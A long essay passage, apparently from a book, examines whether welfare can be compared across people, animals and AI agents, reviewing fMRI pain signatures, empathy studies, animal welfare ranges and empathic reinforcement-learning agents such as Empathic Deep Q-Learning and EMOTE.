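A lot of evidence suggests that some brain regions respond to value. *The valuation system* (2013) pooled 206 fMRI studies and found regions whose activity varies with how much people value their options, though in some of them activity can either rise or fall as value increases. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead, tracks the rate at which people trade money for a look at an attractive face. That article nevertheless argues against concluding that the brain has a common currency, and some neuroscientists think people make many choices without computing values.

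Suppose the defenders are right, and matching regions in Ann's and Bob's brains both pass the test. The concert ticket raises the signal by 2 units in Ann and 1 unit in Bob. A good dinner raises it by 1 unit in Ann and half a unit in Bob. Both signals fit the friends' choices, since each prefers the ticket. But if we double all of Bob's readings, they fit his choices just as well, and he now seems to gain as much as Ann.

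The test works within one brain because we can check the signals against the person's choices between the two rewards. Bob is indifferent between the water and the £2, so his responses to them should match. We can't check in this way whether his response to the ticket should match Ann's, because neither of them can choose between having her enjoyment and having his. The size of an fMRI response also depends on a person's blood vessels and on the scanner, so a difference between two people's readings may have nothing to do with value.

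The Philosophers' Magazine's *Do our brains make us utilitarians* argues that a common neural scale defuses the traditional objections to utilitarianism, including the objection that experiences can't be compared. Such a scale can help with the old problem of comparing one person's pleasure in a hamburger with the same person's pleasure in Shakespeare. But utilitarians also have to add one person's pleasure to another's, which requires a scale that covers both brains. The article grants that having a common neural scale in our heads wouldn't make its results morally right.

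In the experiment described in *Neural reward representations enable utilitarian welfare maximization*, participants learned what others liked by watching them choose, then made decisions for a group whose members wanted different things. Neuroscience News' *How We Optimize Decisions for Mutual Benefit* reports that activity in the participants' ventromedial prefrontal cortex represented how strong the others' preferences were. The study's abstract concludes that people can represent others' preferences on a common scale.

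This is good evidence that people make interpersonal comparisons, and it may show where in the brain they do it. But the scale is in the observer's brain. If Ann watches Bob and Carol choose, and her brain represents Bob's preference as stronger, she may be right or wrong. Another observer's brain could represent Carol's as stronger. To find out who was right, we would need to compare Bob and Carol without relying on anyone's judgement of them.

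### A signature of pain

Pain seems more promising than enjoyment because researchers can produce it in a controlled way and most people agree about what causes it. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) tried to estimate how intense a person's pain was from a brain scan. They applied heat to the left forearms of 114 healthy people across four studies.

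They used the first study, with 20 people, to train the measure. For each person they found one temperature that felt merely warm and three that hurt, which the person rated 1, 3, 5 and 7 on a nine-point scale. They then divided the relevant parts of the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and had a computer find a weight for each voxel so that

predicted pain = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

came as close as possible to the ratings. Here aᵢ is the activity in voxel i and wᵢ is its weight, which may be negative. The weights are the same for everyone, and together they form the signature.

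To test the signature on new people, the researchers trained it on 19 participants, predicted the ratings of the twentieth, and repeated this for each participant. The predictions were off by about one point on average. They then applied the finished signature to 33 other people in a different scanner. With a single cut-off for everybody, it correctly identified 93% of painful conditions and 93% of painless ones. When the researchers instead used it to tell which of two scans of the same person showed more pain, it was right for every participant.

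The signature doesn't respond to everything unpleasant. In the third study, of 40 people who had recently gone through a painful break-up, it responded much more strongly to heat than to photographs of their former partners. In the fourth, the opioid remifentanil reduced the response to painful heat by 53%, whether or not participants knew they were getting the drug. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, a later study of the signature, notes that it follows people's reported pain more closely than it follows the temperature. The signature tends to respond more strongly when the same heat hurts more.

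The most accurate test compares two scans of one person rather than scans of two people. Wager and colleagues point out that this doesn't require people to use the rating scale in the same way, or scanners to give readings on the same scale. A single cut-off for everybody is closer to what we need to compare Ann with Bob, but it was less accurate. In the third study, the cut-off from the first study detected 85% of painful conditions but also classified 22% of the merely warm ones as painful. Wager and colleagues say that doctors couldn't use the signature without calibrating it across people.

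The deeper problem is that, before scanning anyone, the researchers built into the training the assumption that equal ratings mean equal pain. If Ann rates her pain 7 at 45 degrees and Bob rates his 7 at 49, the computer treats these as the same amount of pain. That is correct if Bob is less sensitive to heat. But 49 degrees may hurt him far more than 45 degrees hurts her, and he may be reluctant to use high numbers.

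However, the signature uses the same weights for everyone, so two people with identical brain activity get identical predictions even if one would rate the pain 4 and the other 7. A reading of 5 means roughly that people with this activity say 5 on average. This resembles the correction that Benjamin and colleagues made with their calibration questions, and may well be a fairer basis for comparison than raw ratings. But it replaces the assumption that people report alike with the assumption that equal activity means equal pain. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, connects interpersonal comparison with this assumption, that types of mental state correspond to types of brain state. The assumption is plausible for healthy adults, but a scan that shows only the activity can't test it.

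Training on different data can also produce a different signature. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* describes an experiment in which researchers measured pain by people's facial expressions instead of their ratings. Existing signatures, including those for pain ratings, could not predict the facial expressions. The researchers then trained a new signature on the expressions, and it had little or no overlap with the old ones. If Bob has the higher reading on the ratings signature and Ann has the higher reading on the facial one, we have to decide which signature better reflects how much pain hurts. People can hide or exaggerate their pain in both their faces and their ratings, so that possibility alone doesn't favor the ratings signature.

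The signature would be most useful for those who can't rate their own pain. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* applies adult signatures to babies. Earlier scans had found broadly similar responses to painful stimuli in babies and adults, though babies showed, for example, extra activity in the hippocampus and none in the amygdala, which plays a part in fear. A baby with the same reading as an adult might therefore feel less pain, because it doesn't dread what comes next, or more, because it can't tell itself that the pain will stop. Wager and colleagues acknowledge that a low reading wouldn't rule out pain, since someone's pain may have an unusual basis in the brain.

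### Feeling pain and seeing it

If seeing Bob in pain put Ann's brain into the same state as his, we might be able to compare his pain with hers by looking only at her brain. Singer and colleagues seemed to find something like this in *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004). They scanned volunteers during a painful stimulus, and again when a signal indicated that a loved one in the same room was receiving a similar one.

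The volunteers' own pain and another person's pain both activated several brain regions, including the anterior insula, a fold behind the temples, and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies between the two halves of the brain. Other regions, which register where and how strongly something touches the body, responded only to the volunteers' own pain. Singer and colleagues concluded that empathy involves the unpleasantness of pain without its sensory qualities. On this view, when Ann sees Bob hurt his hand, she shares some of his distress but doesn't feel anything in her own hand.

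Some of the same brain regions are active when people feel pain and when they see someone else in pain, but this overlap is weak evidence of a shared feeling. Each region contains many nerve cells, and different groups of them may be active in the two cases. *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?*, which combines many earlier experiments, found that seeing people in other unpleasant states activates several of the same regions as seeing them in pain. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* reports that the anterior insula also responds when people born unable to feel pain look at pictures of injuries. These people are distressed, but they can't be reliving pain of their own.

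Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, looked at patterns of brain activity instead of whole regions. In their main study, 28 people felt three levels of heat on an arm and a foot. They also looked at photographs of injured hands and feet while imagining the injuries were happening to them. After each trial, they rated how intense the pain was.

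The researchers applied Wager's signature to the scans. They also used the same method to train a second signature on the ratings of the photographs. The table shows how often each signature gave a higher reading for the more intense of two conditions, when guessing would be right half the time:

| | Strong or weak heat | Severe or mild injury in a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Signature of felt pain | 100% | 32% |
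| Signature of observed pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither the 32% nor the 64% differed significantly from chance. Even within the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, where activity overlapped as it had in Singer and colleagues' study, a pattern that tracked one kind of pain didn't predict the other. The signature of observed pain relied more on regions that we use to think about other people's thoughts and intentions.

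In a smaller study, 15 people received electric shocks and looked at pictures of other people's pain without having to imagine it as their own. The signature of felt pain responded more to the shocks in all 15 people, and the signature of observed pain responded more to the pictures in 11. With so few people, 11 out of 15 is not clearly better than chance, although the average difference was statistically significant.

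Krishnan and colleagues admit that their method might miss some of what the two kinds of pain have in common. A photograph of an anonymous hand is also much less upsetting than a loved one in pain a few feet away, so the results don't directly contradict those of Singer and colleagues. But the participants were trying to imagine the injuries as their own, which should have made the two patterns more alike. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* describes how findings like these have undermined a former consensus that the two experiences are closely connected. Drugs that block opioids do affect the brain's responses to both, which is still some evidence for a connection. Zaki et al. (2007) had already suggested a reason to expect a difference: only people who are in pain themselves may need to cope with it.

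According to simulation theory, Ann uses her own mind as a model of Bob's. This doesn't require her to feel his pain, because she could simulate his state with other parts of her brain, as we can imagine a loud noise without hearing one. But the experiment makes it less plausible that she works out how much he suffers by feeling a weaker version of his pain.

Even if Singer and colleagues are right and Ann shares Bob's distress, the strength of her response doesn't measure his pain. They found that activity in the shared regions was greater in people who scored higher on tests of empathy. Suppose Ann and a less sympathetic friend both watch Bob burn his hand. Ann's brain responds more strongly than her friend's, though both are watching the same pain. Ann will probably also respond more to Bob's pain than to an equal pain in a stranger, so if she judged pain by her own response, she would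 conclude that the people she loves suffer more than everyone else.

### Hens, pigs and similarity

Animals can't rate their pain, and the signature's weights don't apply to a brain with a different shape. But a charity deciding whether to spend its money on hens or pigs has to compare them somehow. The philosopher Heather Browning argues that the evidence underdetermines the comparison, as List argued for people. If a pig's stress hormones rise twice as much as a hen's after a journey by lorry, the pig may be suffering twice as much, or pigs may produce more of the hormone for the same amount of suffering.

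To compare two animals' welfare, we can assume that they are similar in one way and use measurements to find out how they differ in another. We might assume that the best and worst extremes of welfare are the same for both animals. Then, if each animal's hormones are halfway between its own lowest and highest levels, we take the two to be equally badly off, even though the levels are different. Faunalytics' *The Challenges Of Making Animal Welfare Comparisons*, a summary of Browning's work, describes another assumption, that animals respond to a given experience in the same way. Under that assumption, an animal that cries twice as loudly is suffering twice as much.

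These assumptions can't both be right if the animals' lowest and highest levels differ, so we need a reason to prefer one. Faunalytics mentions brain anatomy and evolutionary history. Two hens of the same breed have very similar brains, and their cries evolved for the same purposes, so it is reasonable to read their cries in the same way. This is much less reasonable for a hen and a sheep. Sheep have an evolutionary reason to stay quiet when injured, because showing weakness may attract a wolf, while a young bird whose parents bring food when it calls has a reason to be loud.

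Browning thinks our similarity assumptions are better justified in some cases than in others, and that when none is justified we should look for another way to decide. We could ask, for example, how many animals each policy would help and how much each animal's life would improve by the standards of its species. This is useful, but the charity would still have to decide how much a hen's improvement counts against a pig's.

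### Estimating welfare ranges

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities, set out a more ambitious approach in *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status*. It is easiest to explain using a welfare range, the distance between the best and worst welfare that a kind of animal can have. If we give humans a range of 1, an animal with a range of 0.5 can gain or lose at most half as much as a human.

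Under the plan, researchers first decide which characteristics affect how much welfare an animal can have, such as the ability to feel pain intensely or to remember it. They then find a measurable indicator, or proxy, for each characteristic and weight each proxy by its importance. Finally, they search the scientific literature and score each species on the proxies. They estimate their uncertainty at every step and check which changes in the assumptions would most affect the results. Rethink Priorities expected the project to take between 5,000 and 7,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work.

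Suppose, as a simplification, that there are only two proxies: whether injured animals will choose bitter food that contains a painkiller, and whether they plan for the next day. Humans do both, and suppose hens do only the first. If the first proxy has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, the hen's welfare range is 0.8 of a human's. If the weights are reversed, it is 0.2. Two researchers who use these different weights could agree about everything hens do, but their estimates would differ by a factor of four. A researcher who isn't sure which weights are right, or whether hens can plan, should give a wide interval instead of a single number.

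A range does not yet tell us how much an animal gains from a policy. For that we also need to know how far the policy moves the animal within its range:

gain = welfare range × share of the range.

Suppose leaving a cage raises a hen's welfare by 20% of her range, and a medical treatment raises a human's by 8% of theirs. If the human range is set at 1, the human gains 0.08. The hen gains 0.16 if her range is 0.8 but only 0.04 if it is 0.2, so she gains more than the human if her range is above 0.4. If the money for the treatment could instead free a thousand hens, the hens would gain more in total as long as each hen's range is above 0.0004. As in Sen's example of Nero, even a very uncertain comparison can be enough to tell which total is larger when one side has far more individuals.

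The most serious objection is that the proxies may indicate the wrong thing. An animal that plans and remembers has a more complicated mind, but it may not feel a burn more intensely than a simpler animal does. One could even argue that it feels the burn less. A person in pain at the dentist can think about something else and knows that it will be over soon, while a hen's whole mind may be taken up with her pain. If so, planning should count as evidence against a wide range of pain. Observing more hens can't settle whether planning should count for or against, let alone by how much, because the question is how what we observe relates to what they feel.

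The choice of proxies also depends on what welfare is. A hedonist will look for signs of intense feeling. A desire theorist will care more about what animals want and how strongly, and an objective-list theorist may think humans have a wider welfare range because only they can write novels or understand physics. Averaging over these theories gives a number, but the weights also need justification.

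Another worry is that the list of characteristics starts from what matters to humans. If we score animals by how closely they resemble us, no animal can score above 1. But a dog may get pleasures from smell that we cannot imagine, and a migrating bird may suffer from confinement in a way that no human does. Researchers could add proxies for such experiences, but they would have to guess how much weight to give something they have never felt.

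These objections make precise figures hard to defend, but refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the comparison. Fischer's *Weighing Animal Welfare*, which develops and applies a method for comparing species, points out that governments and charities already make decisions that assume some view of how species compare. A charity that spends nothing on fish is acting as if fish had very little to gain. Giving each proxy an explicit weight at least lets others see where they disagree. Giving every species a range of 1 is also an assumption, because it applies the equal-ranges rule across species. If bees have any welfare at all, moving a bee from its worst state to its best would then matter as much as doing the same for a human.

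As its title suggests, Rethink Priorities' plan also covers moral status, which is how much an animal's interests count morally. This is separate from how much welfare the animal can have. Someone might believe that a pig suffers as much as a child from the same injury and still think we should help the child first. Whether or not that belief is defensible, lowering the estimate of the pig's welfare range would be the wrong way to express it.

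### Which similarities artificial systems lack

The case for comparing two people, or a person and a pig, rests on their similar bodies and shared ancestry. Pigs have nerves that respond to injury, and their brains and ours developed from those of a common ancestor that also had to avoid injury. A robot has no such nerves or ancestry. Its designers can add a sensor that detects damage to its arm, but a car can be fitted with a damage sensor too. Unlike the pig's nerves, the sensor gives us no reason to expect a feeling of any particular strength, or any feeling at all.

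Similarity in behaviour is also weaker evidence of welfare in AI systems than in animals. An injured pig squeals without having been taught to sound as if it is in pain. A language model learns from human writing, which includes detailed descriptions of pain, so if it writes that it is in agony, its training could explain those words whether or not it feels anything. Other behavioural proxies can be built in deliberately. If we scored robots by whether they protect a damaged arm, a company could easily program its robots to do so. This doesn't show that such systems have no welfare, but we can't infer how much they have by reading their behaviour as we would an animal's.

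Artificial systems resemble us in one respect. The JST researchers used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to calculate how far events differed from what people expected, and looked for brain activity that tracked these differences. The same equations might describe how Bob learns which café he likes and how a robot learns which route is fastest. But this doesn't put Bob's values and the robot's on a common scale, because the size of the robot's values depends on the arbitrary size of the rewards its designers chose.

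The comparison is much easier between two copies of the same program. If they run on identical machines and receive identical inputs, they will do the same calculations, so nothing could make one a thousand times more sensitive than the other. If such programs have any welfare, we would have better grounds for saying that two copies are equally well off than for saying it of any two people, since even identical twins are less alike. But we might still not know whether either copy is well or badly off, or how its welfare compares with Bob's.

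## Machines that value another's state with their own value function

Two copies of one program would be easy to compare, but a robot usually works among people, animals and machines that are not copies of it. One way to make it consider them is to have it estimate what their situation would be worth to itself, as if they were copies, and give that estimate some weight when it acts. According to simulation theory, Ann does much the same when she uses her own mind as a model of Bob's. We can inspect the robot's numbers, unlike Ann's, so we can find out which parts of the comparison it learned and which parts its designers supplied.

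### Trading places with a cat

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an early system of this kind, motivated by concern about side effects. A designer who rewards a robot for cleaning a room may forget to penalise it for vacuuming the cat, and nobody can list in advance every way a robot might hurt someone. But a robot that has learned that falls damage it could treat this as evidence that falls are bad for others too.

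They started from a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns a value function Q(s, a) by trial and error. After each step, training moves the network's estimate towards the target

y = r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a),

where r is the reward the robot has just received, s′ is the new state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Bussmann and colleagues added a second network, which chooses the robot's actions. To train it, the program takes the new state and swaps the two agents, so that the robot stands where the cat was and the cat stands where the robot was. If s″ is this imagined state, the second network's target is

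yₑ = βy + (1 − β)γ maxₐ Q(s″, a).

The number β sets how selfish the robot is. When β is 1, the robot is an ordinary Q-learner, and when β is 0, it acts only for what it estimates to be the cat's reward.

Suppose the robot can cut across the room or go round the edge. By its own estimates, cutting across is worth 12 to it and leaves the cat in a position worth 2, while going round is worth 10 and leaves the cat in a position worth 8. If β is 0.5, cutting across scores 7 and going round scores 9, so the robot goes round. It cuts across only if β is above 0.75.

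In the first experiment, a simulated robot and cat shared a grid. The robot earned a reward of 1 for each step it stayed working, up to 500 steps, and the cat moved at random. When they collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. Harm to the robot ended the episode, while a harmed cat left the room. A selfish robot had a reason to attack the cat because it was the only danger the robot faced.

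Over five runs of each version, robots with a lower β harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived for less time, though they eventually found ways to stay intact without harming the cat. For comparison, Bussmann and colleagues trained an ordinary Q-learner with a penalty of 100 for harming the cat, and this also reduced the harm. The empathic robot didn't need this penalty because it had learned from its own accidents that being hit is bad.

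Somebody has to tell the program what the robot should trade places with. The program can swap the robot with a cardboard box as easily as with a cat, and it will then assign a value to the box's position too. Using the swap to measure welfare therefore assumes that the other thing can be better or worse off.

The value it gives the cat is also the value of being a robot in the cat's place. The formula uses the best available action in the imagined state, so it assumes that the cat would dodge as well as the robot does. The cat moves at random and can't dodge, so some positions will look safer for it than they are, even if a collision would hurt both equally.

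### Sharing batteries fairly

The second experiment replaced the cat with a simulated human, who also moved at random, and put nine batteries on the grid. The first battery an agent collected was worth 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. Bussmann and colleagues tested whether the robot would leave some batteries for the human, who might benefit more from them. The robot's view of the grid showed how many batteries each of them had, so after a swap it could estimate what another battery would be worth to someone who had as many as the human.

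They measured how fair the result was by

equality = 2 × (smaller total reward) / (sum of both total rewards),

which is 1 when the robot and the human get the same total and 0 when one of them gets nothing. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary Q-learner whose rewards they multiplied by the current equality score. The more selfish the empathic robot was, the more batteries it took. Equality was highest at a β of 0.5. At 1 the robot hoarded, and at 0.25 it ended up with fewer batteries than the human.

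The score can add and compare the two totals only because the experimenters gave the human the same schedule of rewards as the robot. The result is therefore evidence that equal weights produce a fair division only under that assumption. If the robot takes five batteries, worth 4.0 to it, and the human takes four, worth 3.4, equality is 0.92. If each battery were worth three times as much to the human, the same division would score only 0.56, and the most equal division would give the robot seven batteries and the human two. A rule that maximised the total would instead give the human seven or eight.

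The robot would behave the same way in both cases, because it estimates the human's rewards from its own rather than observing them. The experiment therefore shows that the robot shares when the human is like it, but can't show that the robot would notice if the human were different.

Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption often fails. They note that a designer may reward a robot for plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat gets nothing from doing so. Two people can also disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting. The robot applies the golden rule directly, and Bussmann and colleagues suggest that it may often need the platinum rule instead, which would require it to learn what the cat wants. They also suggest separating kinds of reward, so that the robot projects physical damage onto others but not the rewards of its particular job.

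These proposals would make the robot much better at judging what is bad for a cat, but would help it less in judging how bad it is. A collision may leave both the cat and the robot worse off, which is enough to include collisions among the things the robot projects onto the cat. But the robot would still be using the value of its own loss as the value of the cat's.

If there were several other agents, the robot would also need a way to combine its estimates. Bussmann and colleagues mention taking the average or the minimum. Averaging requires units of welfare that are comparable across agents, while taking the minimum requires comparable levels. The robot would get both by valuing each agent's position as if the robot were in it.

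### Liquorice and chocolate

A later system, *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023), drops the assumption that the other agent likes what the learning agent likes. The paper gives the example of a person who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice. Seeing someone else enjoy liquorice means little to her until she imagines that it is chocolate. The system makes this kind of substitution with a neural network, which changes the other agent's situation into one that the learning agent would respond to in the same way.

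Suppose Ann's program collects green pellets and Bob's collects red ones, and Bob's moves left towards a red pellet. Ann's program wouldn't move left in that position. If the network recolours the pellet green, it would. The recoloured scene is what Senadeera and colleagues call an empathetic state, and they define it by the condition

argmaxₐ Q(sₑ, a) = a_other,

which means that the action Ann's program values most in the changed state sₑ is the one Bob's program actually took. Her program then reads off the value of that state from its own value function and uses it as an estimate of the value for Bob's. A further calculation turns these values into estimated rewards for particular events.

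The tests used four small games in which a learning agent could open a door for another agent or harm that agent. The learner often opened the door, even though it lost a point by doing so and could win without it. In the games that rewarded harming the other agent, it caused harm less often than a selfish learner did. The networks also produced scenes that people could check by eye, usually changing the other agent's pellets to the learner's colour and replacing the learner's pellets, which the other agent ignored, with floor.

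An earlier system by some of the same researchers inferred the other agent's rewards directly from its behaviour, then rescaled them so that their absolute values summed to the same total as the learner's. This normalisation is much like equal ranges and had similar trouble with irrelevant features. In one game, it gave pressing a button a large positive value for the other agent, but a small negative value in a slightly different layout. *EMOTE* was more consistent. Senadeera and colleagues count it as an advantage that *EMOTE* needs no rescaling, because estimates from the learner's own value function will already be similar in size to the learner's values.

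They will be, but this doesn't show that the two agents have similar amounts at stake. If we multiply all of Bob's rewards by 10, his program makes the same moves, so Ann's program arrives at the same estimates. If we multiply her rewards by 10 instead, her estimates of his rewards go up about tenfold, although nothing about him has changed.

Matching actions can't even settle which of her own pleasures corresponds to his. Suppose Ann would walk left for chocolate, which is worth 10 to her, and also for toffee, which is worth 2. Either sweet could replace the liquorice that Bob walks towards. The program chooses between them by minimising

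(1 − δ) × action error + δ × change to the scene,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. The second part favours whichever sweet looks more like liquorice. The first part becomes smaller the more decisively Ann's value function favours walking left, so it tends to favour chocolate, however mildly Bob likes liquorice. Neither part measures the strength of his liking.

In *EMOTE*, the common scale for the two agents comes from the design, not from the other agent's behaviour. This may not matter for many purposes. An agent that knows which pellets another agent wants can avoid taking them, and a rough guess about how important they are to the other agent is better than ignoring them. Assuming that similar agents have similar stakes is also a reasonable first guess, for the same reason that it was reasonable to read two hens' cries in the same way.

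### Coupling one body to another

An agent could respond directly to the state of another agent's body, without working out what the other's position would be worth to itself. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave simulated agents an energy level to keep near a set point, as animals keep their temperature or blood sugar within limits. An agent's drive, D, measures how far its energy is from that point, and its reward is proportional to how much D falls from one moment to the next.

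Their first task resembles experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh to a monkey that had none. One agent, the possessor, can eat food or pass it to the other, the partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. Eating restores the possessor's energy, and passing restores the partner's. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

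In some versions, Yoshida and Man made the possessor's drive depend on the partner's as well:

D = D_self + wD_partner, with w = 0.5.

They compared four conditions. In the first, the possessor could not observe the partner's energy and was not affected by it. In the "cognitive" condition, it could observe the partner's energy but was not affected by it. In the "affective" condition, it could not observe the partner's energy, but its own drive included the partner's drive. In the "full" condition, it could observe the partner's energy and its drive included the partner's.

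Without coupling, the possessor rarely passed food and the episodes were short, whether or not it could see that the partner was starving. With coupling, it fed the partner and the episodes lasted a long time. A coupled possessor that couldn't observe its partner passed food very often, apparently as a precaution. One that could observe its partner was more likely to pass food when the partner needed it. Each result comes from 20 training runs.

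The drives explain why the possessor shares. In this task an agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, so recovering is worth 2.94 to the possessor. The partner's recovery is worth half as much to it, 1.47. If only the partner is low, passing food gains the possessor 1.47 but carries a 10% risk of losing 2.94, an average loss of about 0.29. If both are low, the possessor does better to eat first, considering only the next step. These figures would change with a different w or a different drive function for the partner. Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same function.

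In two harder tasks, again only coupled agents learned to help. In one, the possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares to a trapped partner. In the other, both agents moved about freely, and either occasionally had an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought it food.

So far the possessor had received the partner's exact energy level. Yoshida and Man then replaced this information with an outward expression, a set of five numbers that a fixed network computed from each agent's energy. Both agents had the same network. The possessor trained a decoder to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to the partner's expression.

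In the carrying task, these were the average numbers of steps that both agents lasted:

| | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| No coupling, possessor sees raw expression | 356 | 368 |
| No coupling, possessor sees decoded energy | 342 | 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupling, possessor sees raw expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupling, possessor sees decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

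Coupled agents survived longer when the decoder was trained, though their average survival times are uncertain by several hundred steps. But even with an untrained decoder, whose readings were essentially arbitrary, they survived several times as long as uncoupled agents. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and don't have a full explanation. Keeping a partner alive is therefore weak evidence that an agent has read the partner's condition correctly.

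The decoder learns only from the possessor's own body, so it could read the possessor's energy perfectly and still misread a partner whose expressions work differently. The training error would not show this. Yoshida and Man avoid the problem by giving both agents the same expression network, on the grounds that animals of one species express their feelings in similar ways. List needed the same kind of assumption to compare two people's pulses, but Yoshida and Man could make it true by programming the agents that way.

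As an illustration of what could happen otherwise, take the carrying task, where the drive is the square of the energy deficit. Suppose the partner's expressions are so vivid that the possessor reads every deficit as twice its actual size. If the true deficit is x, the partner's contribution to the possessor's drive is

0.5 × (2x)² = 2x².

The partner's need now has an effective weight of 2 instead of 0.5. If the partner is stoical and the possessor reads the deficit as half its size, the contribution is 0.5 × (x/2)² = 0.125x², so the weight falls to 0.125. Misreading the deficit by a factor of two in either direction changes the weight by a factor of four.

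Suppose the possessor in the same illustration divides a fixed amount of food and carrying it takes no effort. It would minimize its total drive by leaving the partner with a deficit twice its own if it reads the partner correctly, half its own if the partner is vivid, and eight times its own if the partner is stoical. The designers would have set w to 0.5 in all three cases, so anyone who looked only at the settings would think the possessor treated the partners alike.

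### Imagining many possible tastes

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, object that Empathic Deep Q-Learning judges another agent's situation by the robot's own task. Their alternative is to judge it by many made-up tasks. The agent learns a separate value function for each of N random sets of rewards, using its ordinary experience of moving around. The benefit of action a to another agent is then

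E = (1/N) Σᵢ [Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, do nothing)],

where s_other is the state from the other agent's position. The agent's total reward combines E with the reward for its task and a penalty for side effects, which it calculates from the same value functions.

The test is named after a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It can smash vats, and if it walks into one it stays there until the episode ends. It learns that a vat is a bad place to be under nearly any set of rewards, because most possible rewards are outside it.

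When a person was in a vat away from the agent's shortest route, the full system rescued them in 99.8% of the last 100 training episodes, while an agent with only the task reward never did. When an empty vat stood on the direct route, the full system left it intact 99.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the task-only agent. An agent using Empathic Deep Q-Learning sometimes rescued people close to its route but did badly when it had to make a detour. Giving the other person more weight could also make an agent go further out of its way, so this poor performance isn't evidence that the agent underestimated the harm to them.

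Averaging over random tastes is a clever way to avoid projecting one's own. The average roughly measures the value of being able to get to places, and losing that is bad for almost anyone who has fallen into a vat. But someone who has climbed into one to hide from the rain will seem to need rescuing too. The method also gives everyone in the same position the same score, whether they are terrified or bored. Tong and colleagues found that changing the weights on empathy and side effects between 1 and 20 usually made little difference to what the agent did. That is reassuring in this game, where the agent weighs a life against a pot. A more informative test would be a rescue in which the agent or a third person loses something closer in value to what the trapped person stands to lose.

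### When the payoffs are already known

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separate predicting what a partner will do from caring how it fares. In active inference, an agent scores possible actions by a quantity called expected free energy and prefers lower scores. Leaving aside a term for gaining information, the score here is just the expected payoff with its sign reversed. An empathic agent uses

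G = (1 − λ)G_self + λG_other,

where λ is the weight it gives to its partner's payoff.

The agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. When its partner is going to cooperate, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting gets 2 fewer points, and its partner gets 3 more. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if 3λ > 2(1 − λ), or λ > 0.4. In the simulations, pairs of agents with the same λ both cooperated in about 53% of rounds when λ was 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7.

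Agents with a λ of 0 almost never reached mutual cooperation, even when they learned to predict each other. This agrees with Yoshida and Man's finding that observing a partner's hunger isn't enough to make an agent share food. But an agent that did care about its partner, with a λ of 0.6, kept cooperating even when the partner was selfish and always defected, and it ended every round about 5 points behind. It could learn what sort of partner it had, but it couldn't change its λ in response.

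The empathic agent doesn't have to estimate the partner's payoffs, because it reads them from the same table as its own. If one of the partner's points were worth half as much as one of the agent's, the threshold for cooperation would rise from 0.4 to about 0.57, and an agent that weighted both equally would defect. If the partner's point were worth twice as much, the threshold would be 0.25. The agents learn about four features of their partners, including how much the partners care about them, but they don't learn how much a point is worth to a partner.

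They could hardly have learned this by watching. Albarracin and colleagues show that multiplying both of an agent's weights by the same number changes its behaviour in exactly the same way as making its choices less random. So an agent that almost always picks its better option may have a lot at stake, or it may have little at stake and rarely make mistakes. An observer who treats decisiveness as a sign of strong preference has to assume that both agents are equally prone to error.

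### Empathy as a side effect of learning

In all these systems, somebody wrote the term for the other agent into the program. Beren Millidge suggested in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that a similar term could arise without being programmed. On his account, a brain learns to predict reward from its representation of the situation. Ann's brain represents her own burnt hand and Bob's in similar ways, so a system that has learned to expect something bad from the first will partly expect it from the second. Evolution could then strengthen or weaken this response depending on whether it was useful.

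One difficulty is that Ann's hand doesn't hurt when Bob burns his. A system that predicted pain for her would be wrong each time and should learn to tell the two cases apart. Krishnan and colleagues found that felt and observed pain have different patterns in the brain, as we would expect if people do learn this. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains might produce social instincts, gives innate circuits a larger role. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he proposes that older parts of the brain detect brief, involuntary simulations of other people's feelings and react to them. The reaction may be sympathy for a friend or satisfaction at a rival's misfortune.

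Byrnes's proposal seems to better explain why empathy lasts and is so selective. It is also closer to Yoshida and Man's agents, which shared food only when the designers built the partner's drive into the agent's own. Empathic Deep Q-Learning avoids the difficulty differently. The robot trains its value function only on its own rewards and never receives one in an imagined position, so no reward ever contradicts its estimate for the cat.

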